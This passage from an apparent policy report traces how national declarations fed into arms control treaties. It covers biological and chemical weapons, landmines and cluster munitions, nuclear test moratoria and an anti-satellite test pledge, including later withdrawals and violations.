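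The FBI and the Army, however, had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since the mid-1960s. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. Kissinger's staff learned of this only in 1971, and the messages then stopped. Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but doubts that it affected the Soviet decision. It does not appear in the Central Committee documents he has seen, though those date only from 1986 to 1992.

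The treaty gave other states few ways to detect violations or respond to them. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the US government asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and accused the United States of harming the convention.

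The Politburo discussed cutting back the programme in November 1986, but the Biological Weapons Convention, by then in force for eleven years, had little to do with it. According to CISSM, Politburo members expected the separate talks on chemical weapons to produce a treaty under which foreign inspectors would visit Soviet sites. That prospect influenced them more than the convention had. They planned to destroy the biological stockpile but keep the rest of the programme, and the destruction did not start until about 1989.

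President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Russian officials went back to denying it after Vladimir Putin took office, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on a mandate to negotiate measures to strengthen it, as Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in the effort, recall. The talks ran until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. Tuzmukhamedov (2021), in an introduction to the convention for the United Nations, counted 183 parties, and a few more have joined since.

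Formally, the case satisfies the strong form of the claim. But the treaty required the United States to do only what it had already done, and the Soviet Union, which would have had to give something up, did not comply.

### The long road to a chemical treaty

Chemical weapons were harder to ban because states valued them more. Armies had used them on a large scale in the First World War, and many governments still held stocks to deter an attack or retaliate.

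Their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, statements limiting what they accepted when they joined, protected this option. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, reproduces Israel's reservation, under which the protocol will cease to bind Israel toward any enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, fail to respect it. Many other states made similar reservations. Among these states, the protocol worked as a promise not to use the weapons first, and such a promise gives everyone a reason to keep an arsenal.

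Article IX of the biological treaty obliges members to continue negotiating in good faith toward a chemical ban. This duty was what remained of the Soviet Union's demand that the two kinds of weapon be linked. Despite extensive talks, no chemical treaty followed for two decades. American and Soviet negotiators met privately in the late 1970s without success, and the wider talks in Geneva made slow progress.

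In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then vice president, presented a complete American draft treaty in Geneva. One provision would have let inspectors demand access to government sites at very short notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union rejected this as a licence to spy, and critics in the West suspected that the Reagan administration, which wanted money from Congress for new chemical weapons, had written it to be rejected. The draft nevertheless made compulsory inspection central to the negotiation.

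The Soviet Union reversed its position in August 1987, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted compulsory inspections without a right of refusal. The United States now had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at its own most secret sites, and it retreated. In 1991 it and several allies proposed that the inspected state should be able to limit access. The final treaty adopted a compromise called managed access, which requires a state to admit inspectors but lets it shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The opening American position may have been partly for show, but it became a serious commitment once the Soviet Union accepted it.

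The next American step made the multilateral talks harder. In June 1990 Bush, by then president, and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and reduce their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002. The Soviet Union had declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 30,000. Each would go down to 500 tons once a global treaty was in force, but the United States wanted to keep those 500 tons, roughly 2 per cent of its stockpile, until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. Governments without such weapons objected that the two largest holders would keep weapons that everyone else had to renounce. The 1990 agreement never entered into force.

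Bush dropped both remaining American conditions on 13 May 1991. He announced that the United States would give up the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, from the day the treaty took effect, and would destroy its whole stockpile within ten years of that date. Unlike Nixon's renunciation, which had applied at once whatever other countries did, Bush's depended on the treaty, so it was closer to a public concession in a negotiation than to unilateral disarmament.

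Bush's 1991 declaration clearly affected the treaty's text. The treaty forbids the use of chemical weapons "under any circumstances", requires members to destroy all of them, and does not allow reservations to its articles. This closed the gap that states had left open in 1925. But the United States itself had proposed the clause on keeping 2 per cent of the weapons, so part of what Bush achieved in 1991 was to remove an obstacle his own government had created.

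By early 1992 the main political disputes over the Chemical Weapons Convention were close to settlement, but the draft was still full of brackets, footnotes and alternative wordings that diplomats had been adding since 1984 to mark their disagreements. On 19 March the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented a clean model text. Australia had filled each gap with a compromise, after asking many governments what they could accept. The chairman of the talks, the German diplomat Adolf von Wagner, then produced his own draft, which drew on the Australian one, and the negotiators finished that summer. The talks required consensus, and no state vetoed the text.

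Australia's paper resembles Norland's paper on cable attacks more than any other national paper in this history does. Australia, which had no chemical weapons, wrote a detailed proposal, and its wording helped shape a treaty that bound the leading powers. But the proposal appeared ten months after Bush had made the largest American concession, and Australia did not have to persuade the United States or Russia that they could do without chemical weapons. The proposal very probably saved the negotiators time and may have prevented another round of stalling.

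The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris in January 1993, and 130 states signed within three days. It needed 65 ratifications to enter into force but, unlike the biological treaty, did not require ratification by any particular country. It was therefore due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the countries with the largest chemical weapons stockpiles had joined. The US Senate approved it on 24 April, by 74 votes to 26. Russia ratified it in November.

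### What else made the chemical ban possible

The declarations came when many other pressures were pushing governments toward a ban. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran from 1983, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a chemical attack on Halabja. The Geneva Protocol had failed, and Western governments worried that more countries would acquire chemical weapons. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to condemn their use and call for a treaty. Bush's 1991 announcement came less than three months after the Gulf War, in which the United States, without using chemical weapons, defeated an enemy that had them.

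The weapons had also lost much of their value to the leading powers. Zilinskas quotes the Soviet general Andrian Danilevich, who said that nuclear weapons had made them a secondary means of war, but the Soviet Union could not concede superiority to the United States and so matched everything it had. If each side kept its arsenal mainly because the other did, reciprocal steps had a good chance of working. In 1985, Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the ageing American stockpile, so US law already required much of what Bush promised in 1991.

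The end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable to a Soviet leadership that had refused them for decades. It is hard to imagine Shevardnadze making his 1987 offer under Brezhnev. The end of the Cold War helped bring about several of the declarations as well as the treaty, so it is difficult to tell how much the declarations themselves contributed to the treaty.

The treaty required inspectors to enter commercial plants, so chemical companies could have stopped it. Instead, their trade associations helped design the inspections to protect trade secrets, and American firms later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The companies supported it because they disliked being associated with poison gas and because the treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out.

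The treaty had too many causes to be credited to any one declaration. Still, there is better evidence that Bush's announcement changed an agreement than that Nixon's did, because comparing the negotiating positions before and after it shows which clauses were dropped. If the American government had still insisted on a right to retaliate and a reserve stockpile in 1992, the treaty would probably have been weaker or come later.

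### Inspection, destruction and violations

The whole biological treaty is barely half as long as a single article of the chemical one, by Tuzmukhamedov's comparison. Much of the difference is verification, which is how states check that others are keeping an agreement. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their stocks and production sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, watch the weapons being destroyed and visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals. A member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. No state has ever done so, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

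Destroying the stockpiles took far longer than the ten years the treaty allowed. Some generals in charge of Russia's arsenal opposed the work and parliament did not fund it, so by April 2001, according to CISSM, Russia had destroyed none of its stockpile. It finished in 2017 with substantial foreign funding. The United States destroyed its last declared weapon on 7 July 2023, and the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, were gone.

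The treaty has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

Some members have broken the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up the stockpile it declared. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, and in 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. Russia denies both charges. Inspectors can confirm that a declared weapon no longer exists and can often establish what was used in an attack, but they may miss a small hidden stock, and a member with powerful allies may go unpunished.

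The chemical treaty's record is still much better than that of the biological treaty in its first two decades. Inspectors observed the complete destruction of the world's two largest chemical arsenals.

### What this route required

In both cases the United States had concluded, for its own reasons, that it could do without the weapon. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were useful. By 1991 the country had a huge conventional advantage and was already committed to destroying its stockpile of chemical weapons.

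The Soviet Union also needed a reason to follow. In 1971 it seems to have wanted the United States to ratify the Geneva Protocol, and by the late 1980s it wanted to end an expensive arms race. It agreed to the biological weapons treaty without disarming, which was possible only because the treaty had no inspections.

Each treaty also needed a draft text. Britain supplied one for biological weapons in 1969 and Australia one for chemical weapons in 1992, and neither country had an arsenal to protect. Their drafts were useful because the states that held these weapons were prepared to change their positions. Before that, Britain's draft had waited twenty months for a serious Soviet answer, and the chemical weapons negotiators had spent years on a document that filled up with brackets marking disputed wording.

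## National bans joined into treaties without the largest powers: landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, and can still do so decades after a war ends. By the early 1990s, doctors and aid workers in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola were treating large numbers of civilians injured by old mines. In October 1992, after lobbying by American veterans, the US Congress suspended exports of these mines for a year, and later extended the moratorium. This was one of the first important national declarations against the weapon. In 1997 most of the world's governments signed a treaty banning it, which the United States has never joined.

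### National bans and a weak protocol

France announced a moratorium on landmine exports in 1993, and about two dozen other governments did the same over the next few years. Countries that sold few mines gave up little by doing this. In March 1995 Belgium went much further and became the first country to ban the weapon by law, including its use by the Belgian army. Norway's parliament voted for a ban a few months later, and in January 1996 Canada suspended its own use, production and export.

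States first tried to agree on a common rule within the CCW by amending its existing protocol on mines, which they finished doing on 3 May 1996. The amended protocol required anti-personnel mines to be detectable and either to self-destruct after a time or to lie in marked and guarded fields, but states could put off some of these changes for up to nine years. Maslen and Herby, who worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross and attended the later treaty negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that more than 40 states already supported a total ban by then, but that many observers thought nothing stricter than the protocol was possible.

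The protocol also had a loophole, because it covered only mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* warned that manufacturers might claim their mines had some other main purpose.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all later accepted this protocol. The consensus rule therefore produced a binding agreement that included the leading powers, but the agreement allowed them to keep their mines.

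### An invitation with a deadline

As the Geneva talks closed, Canada announced it would host a meeting of states that favoured a ban on landmines. The meeting opened in Ottawa in October 1996 with 50 states taking part and 24 observing, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The participants, who included the United States, called for a binding treaty as early as possible but set no date.

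Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then used the closing speech to invite every government back to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a finished treaty. The Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) supported the idea at once, but the governments attending had not expected it. *The Ottawa Process*, a paper on the case's lessons for other campaigners, notes that many delegates criticised Axworthy's plan, having just agreed to something less ambitious. At that point, only about 50 governments, roughly 27 per cent of the UN's members, publicly supported a total ban.

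In December the UN General Assembly passed an American-sponsored resolution that urged states to pursue a legally binding ban. No state voted against it, and ten abstained, including Russia and China. The United States, however, wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Humanitarian Practice Network reported that some commentators suspected opponents of a ban would use that forum to undermine the Canadian plan.

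The table shows how many states took part at each step.

| Step | Date | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| CCW mine talks end | May 1996 | More than 40 support a total ban |
| Ottawa conference | October 1996 | 50 take part, 24 observe |
| General Assembly resolution | December 1996 | 155 or 157 in favour, 10 abstain |
| Vienna meeting on the text | February 1997 | 111 attend |
| Bonn meeting on verification | April 1997 | 121 attend |
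| Brussels conference | June 1997 | 154 or 156 attend, 97 sign its declaration |
| Oslo negotiation | September 1997 | About 90 take part with a vote |
| Signing in Ottawa | December 1997 | 121 or 122 sign |

Where the table gives two figures, the sources differ slightly. Maslen and Herby count 157 votes in the General Assembly, 156 states in Brussels and 121 signatures in Ottawa. The official history, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention*, gives 155 votes and 154 states in Brussels. The campaign's yearly survey, ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, gives 122 signatures.

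The number of governments committed to a landmine ban rose from about 50 in October 1996 to 97 in June 1997 and more than 120 in December. This is about as close as arms control has come to a norm cascade, the rapid spread of a norm among states. These commitments are a better measure of support than attendance, since opponents also came to many of the meetings.

### How the bans became one text

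Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks of Axworthy's speech. Maslen and Herby trace the draft to the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention, so Belgium's law probably served more as an example than as a source of wording.

The hardest question was how to define an anti-personnel mine. At the Vienna meeting, governments were about evenly divided over whether to keep the word "primarily", which came from the CCW protocol's definition. The Red Cross and the ICBL wanted it removed, and Austria removed it from its second draft in March 1997. But many armies fit their anti-tank mines with devices that explode if someone tampers with the mine, and without the word a ban might have covered those mines too. Austria therefore added an exemption for them. Its wording matched a statement that Germany and more than 20 other delegations had made when they adopted the CCW protocol the year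 before. The match is unusually direct evidence of national positions entering a treaty.

Governments also disagreed about verification. Some wanted inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty. The Red Cross argued that a clear prohibition mattered more and that disputes about inspection should not delay it. The final treaty requires members to report on their stocks and minefields and lets them send a fact-finding mission to a suspected violator, but it created no permanent inspectorate.

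In June 1997, 97 states signed the Brussels Declaration, a political statement supporting a total ban on landmines and the destruction of stockpiles, and sent Austria's third draft of the treaty to a negotiating conference in Oslo. Norway, the host, made formal support for the declaration a condition of voting there. If consensus failed on any question, a two-thirds majority could settle it. A government that wanted to weaken the treaty therefore had to endorse a total ban before it could vote on the text, and then win over enough other governments that had also endorsed one.

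The United States decided only in August to take part. It asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped to defend the border with the North, and another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused both requests, after discussing the Korean one at great length. The conference considered letting states postpone some obligations, but the Americans thought the proposed period too short and withdrew. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that the dispute did not substantively change the final draft. China had never taken part in the process, and Russia, India and Pakistan came only as observers, according to Peace Magazine.

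Another government proposed letting a state use mines temporarily "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". The other delegations rejected this too, because they thought any such exception would undermine the whole treaty.

The conference adopted the text on 18 September. Members must never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their minefields. Austria's first draft had allowed one year for stocks and five for minefields. The treaty required ratification by any 40 states and entered into force on 1 March 1999.

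### What the campaign, the Red Cross and the new forum contributed

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in 1992, and by 1997 it had around a thousand member groups. The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, the Peace Prize that October. Global Rift recounts that the committee called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result of their important work". The sequence of events supports that judgement, since campaigners had lobbied for the American moratorium and Belgium's law before they lobbied for the treaty. Much of the apparent link between the national bans and the treaty may therefore come from the campaign that promoted both.

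The bans still helped, because campaigners needed governments to convene a diplomatic conference and vote in it, and governments that had already given up mines, or were about to, could do so with little effect on their armies. Austria wrote the drafts, Belgium and Norway hosted conferences, and Canada set the deadline. Axworthy's invitation probably did more than any single national ban, because it gave other governments a date by which they had to decide, which a country's own ban did not.

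The Red Cross contributed an argument that defence ministries could accept, which was that anti-personnel mines had rarely been decisive in war. Its 1996 study of 26 conflicts since 1940 reached this conclusion, and serving and retired officers from several countries endorsed the findings. The Red Cross also greatly influenced the definition.

The change of forum best explains why the treaty of September 1997 was a total ban when the CCW protocol of May 1996 had been weak. The campaign grew in those sixteen months, and the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the day before the Oslo conference opened, brought it enormous publicity. But neither is likely to have produced a total ban if Russia and China had still had a veto. The new procedure also made it easier for the largest powers to stay outside the treaty.

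### The same method for cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then act much like landmines. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, says the mine ban inspired the treaty against them. The governments behind the cluster munitions treaty followed the earlier process quite closely.

Belgium was also the first country to pass a ban on cluster munitions, in 2006. That summer Israel fired them into southern Lebanon, and the UN estimated that as many as a million bomblets were left unexploded. In November the members of the CCW could not agree to negotiate a treaty, so Norway invited willing states to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments that came promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. As in 1997, states had to endorse a declaration, this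 time the one issued in Wellington, before they could take full part in the final negotiation. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin, and 94 signed it that December. The treaty took effect in August 2010, after 30 states had ratified it.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not join the treaty. The negotiators still made a concession to America's allies by allowing members to conduct joint military operations with a non-member that uses the weapon.

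The leading powers then tried to write their own rules in the CCW. In 2011 the United States, with support from Russia and China, backed a protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, blocked it because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions seem legitimate. Blocking the protocol protected the stronger standard but gave up a weak agreement that might have bound the countries with the largest stocks.

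The second treaty shows that governments could repeat the method, and some campaigners now want to move negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW in the same way. It is weaker evidence about how often declarations lead to treaties, because the two cases are not independent. Many of the same governments and organisations deliberately copied their earlier success.

### What non-members did

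By 2025, 94 members of the mine treaty had destroyed a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. The survey now lists 12 non-members as producers, because they make the weapon or have not promised to stop, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making mines now.

Most of the states with the largest arsenals and armies are outside the treaty, so it clearly fails by the standard of the strong form. Past editions of the survey put Russia's stock alone at about 26 million mines.

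Non-members' behaviour has varied widely. The United States used anti-personnel mines in only one incident after 1997, in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It also gave more money for mine clearance than any other country. Its export moratorium lasted 32 years, until President Joe Biden sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024.

Global Rift goes too far in claiming that even the major holdouts largely avoided using landmines for years. Russia laid mines in Chechnya after the treaty entered into force, and India and Pakistan mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the survey began in 1999. Since 2022, Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine, some of which it made as recently as 2021.

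ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. The campaign's latest survey found new use of mines by Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea, and by Ukraine, which is a member of the mine ban treaty.

### Did stigma restrain them?

Supporters of the treaty argue that it made the weapon shameful, so even governments that hadn't joined hesitated to use it. The political scientist Adam Bower, who makes this case most carefully, argues that the United States moved its policy close to the treaty's rules because other states had come to treat them as the normal standard.

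Governments' votes and statements give some evidence for this. Every year the General Assembly votes on a resolution in support of the treaty. Votes in favour rose from 142 in 1997 to 173 in 2024, while abstentions fell from 18 to 14, and more than a dozen countries joined the treaty after voting for the resolution. When the Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine, it described the decision as a limited exception, which it would have had less reason to do if it felt no stigma.

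But American restraint has other possible causes. The export moratorium came five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it. In 2002 the US Congress's audit office reported that some commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had been reluctant to lay mines, which could slow or endanger their own troops. After that the United States mostly fought wars in which it needed to move quickly and had little use for minefields.

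American policy has also been too unstable to show that the government has accepted a norm. In 1998 President Bill Clinton set a goal of joining the treaty by 2006 if the army could find alternatives. George W. Bush dropped this goal. Barack Obama limited the use of mines to Korea, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. In December 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a policy that lets the military use mines anywhere. Each president could reverse a predecessor's declaration without asking another country or giving the six months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal.

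Stigma probably made using mines politically harder for governments that cared about their reputation among the treaty's members. The United States had many allies in the treaty, so it had far more to lose than Russia or Myanmar. Even so, the stigma seems to have been too weak to restrain the United States during a war in which mines looked useful.

### Members that left

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said that military threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later Finland's prime minister announced that Finland also planned to leave, saying that it faced no immediate military threat but should have more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

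Withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes effect six months after a state gives notice, unless the state is at war by then. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will make mines again. Lebanon has joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. Its government gave much the same reason, saying it needed every available means of defence against Russia. The other four countries had never joined that treaty.

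According to ICBL-CMC, all five had been loyal members of the mine treaty who attended its meetings, voted for the annual resolution and condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024 Finland and the other Nordic countries reaffirmed their commitment to the treaty and urged every state to join it. Less than six months later, Finland announced that it was preparing to leave, which would have been almost impossible to predict from its earlier statements.

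The armed forces' advice had not predicted the withdrawals either. In January 2024 Latvia's military advised against withdrawal, and its commander said that more modern weapons could achieve the same effect. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no need to leave. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability. The governments may have overruled this advice for good reasons, given what Russia was doing in Ukraine, or to show voters and Moscow that they were serious about defence.

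Ukraine could not withdraw, because a member at war stays bound by the treaty until the war ends. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ended. Its foreign ministry said that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an "asymmetric advantage". A draft law also made the legal argument that Ukraine had joined the treaty relying on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it, and that the invasion had fundamentally changed those circumstances.

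ICBL-CMC calls Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful, since members promised to give up mines "under any circumstances" and obviously expected that to include war. Delegates at the Oslo negotiation considered and rejected an exception for national emergencies, which supports this reading. According to Abramson, the members affirmed in December 2025 that the treaty does not allow suspension, so in their view Ukraine's decision never took effect. They did not penalise Ukraine, and they expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals, a response that New Zealand and four Latin American countries thought too mild.

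Ukraine had not fully complied with the treaty even before the suspension. It missed its 2010 deadline to destroy its mine stocks, and Human Rights Watch found evidence that rockets had scattered mines around the city of Izium in 2022, when Russian forces held it. Ukraine says it is still investigating.

The five countries that left had joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack on a NATO or EU country seemed remote and the mines seemed dispensable. Once that changed, they gave notice and left, as the treaty allows. Most of the remaining members have never faced a comparable threat, so their continued membership is only weak evidence that they would keep the commitment under one. Norway is better evidence because it also borders Russia and has stayed in.

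But the treaty also changed what the departing states could do. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. If it had only declared that it would not use them, it would probably still have had them in 2025, but instead it has to start production again.

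## A comparison group: pledges on nuclear tests, anti-satellite tests and cyberspace

The cases so far all ended in treaties. Nuclear tests, anti-satellite tests and cyberspace offer a fairer comparison. Governments made pledges or published legal positions in all three areas, and the outcomes range from a treaty signed within eight weeks to no binding rule. These areas are still not a random sample, since most of the statements came from powerful states and attracted wide attention. Pledges that hardly anyone noticed have probably led to binding agreements less often.

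### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a large series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little with its pledge and Washington would have had to give up much more to match it. The American tests went ahead. In August, scientists from both blocs agreed on how a monitoring system might work. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too, starting on 31 October, when treaty talks were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union had resumed testing that autumn, but it stopped on 3 November.

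For almost three years none of the three countries tested, though they had signed no agreement. The talks stalled over underground explosions. Small ones can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted about twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to test again but would give notice before resuming. France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

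In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists to prepare new tests. The Soviet government announced this only at the end of August, and the first explosion came on 1 September. In October it tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet test, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year. The moratorium did not require notice, as a treaty would have, so the Soviet Union could prepare in secret and resume testing within days of announcing its decision.

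### Eight weeks in 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. No other arms control pledge on record was followed so quickly by a treaty. American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

But Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The United States and Britain had also proposed a full draft of a partial ban in August 1962, which the Soviet Union had rejected. Soviet policy changed the next year. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments in October 1962, radioactive fallout was appearing in milk and children's teeth,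 and the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own nuclear bomb.

The pledge may still have helped. Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. The United States also gave up little by making the pledge, because it had finished its last atmospheric test series in November 1962. The speech probably made an agreement easier to reach, but the treaty would have been quite likely even without the pledge.

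The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty bound the three leading nuclear powers of the time, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, as the strong form of the claim requires. France and China did not join. The three powers kept developing weapons by testing underground, and most of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear explosions came after 1963.

### A moratorium that held and a treaty that is not in force

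In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev unilaterally suspended all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and continued testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, then ended it in February 1987.

A second attempt at a testing moratorium went better because the Cold War was ending. The Soviet Union announced a moratorium in October 1991 and France in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed one on a reluctant President George H. W. Bush, which also stopped British tests because Britain tested in Nevada. China kept testing until July 1996, and France broke its moratorium in 1995 and carried out six more tests.

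Negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, where every member has a veto. The moratoria probably helped, since governments that had already stopped testing had less to give up. Non-nuclear states also pressed for a ban. In 1995 they agreed to extend indefinitely the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear powers promised to finish a test ban by 1996. India vetoed the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which endorsed it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3 (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026).

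The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors and had taken part in the negotiations or the work of the Conference on Disarmament. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a list that included India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want to give up testing while those countries remained free to test. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, as listed in The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023,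 saying it was matching the American position.

The test ban would have taken effect long ago, even without the United States or China, if it had needed ratification by any 65 states, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. Its drafters instead required the leading powers to ratify it first, and it is still not in force.

Nuclear testing still became rare. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, told the General Assembly in August 2026 that there had been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all the publicly confirmed tests after 1996. The promises were part of the reason, but the older nuclear powers also had less need to test because they could check their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

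This restraint has looked less secure since 30 October 2025, when Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein's *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) notes that the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and that later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. The energy secretary said within days that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. The US government has since accused Russia and China of very small secret tests, which both deny. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says the administration took no active steps toward explosive testing in the first eight months of 2026, though he believes the White House is still exploring its options. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports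 that Russian officials blame the United States for keeping the treaty out of force.

If a treaty were in force, its members could request on-site inspections to settle accusations of this kind. Without one, governments have to arrange their own checks. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe each other's experiments. By October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The NNSA had also just set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

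### Why one treaty took weeks and the other is still waiting

| | Partial ban, 1963 | Comprehensive ban, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions banned | In the atmosphere, in space and under water | All |
| Testing still allowed | Underground | None |
| Ratifications required | United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 44 named states |
| Time from signing to entry into force | About two months | Not in force after 30 years |

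The 1963 treaty let the three governments keep testing underground, which they valued most. Each could detect violations from outside the others' territory, for instance with aircraft that sampled the air for radioactive dust. The treaty needed the consent of only those three states, and all of them already wanted it. The comprehensive ban also prohibits underground tests, and very small ones are hard to detect. Any of 44 governments, and in many cases their legislatures, can prevent it from taking effect. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that the United States could not verify compliance and might one day need to test again.

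The moratoria may also have made ratification seem less urgent. Once its rivals had stopped testing, the United States had most of the treaty's benefits and could still resume testing itself. Senators who wanted to keep that option had a reason to prefer the moratorium. This is an inference from their position, and a Senate with different members might have ratified the treaty despite the moratorium.

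### A pledge not to destroy satellites

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile. US Space Command counted more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris that day, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. In April 2022 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of this kind.

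The United States had not carried out a destructive anti-satellite missile test since 2008. The Department of Defense strongly supported the pledge not to conduct such tests, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, because debris interferes with America's own satellites. The foundation, which studies space security, counted 37 other countries that had made the same commitment.

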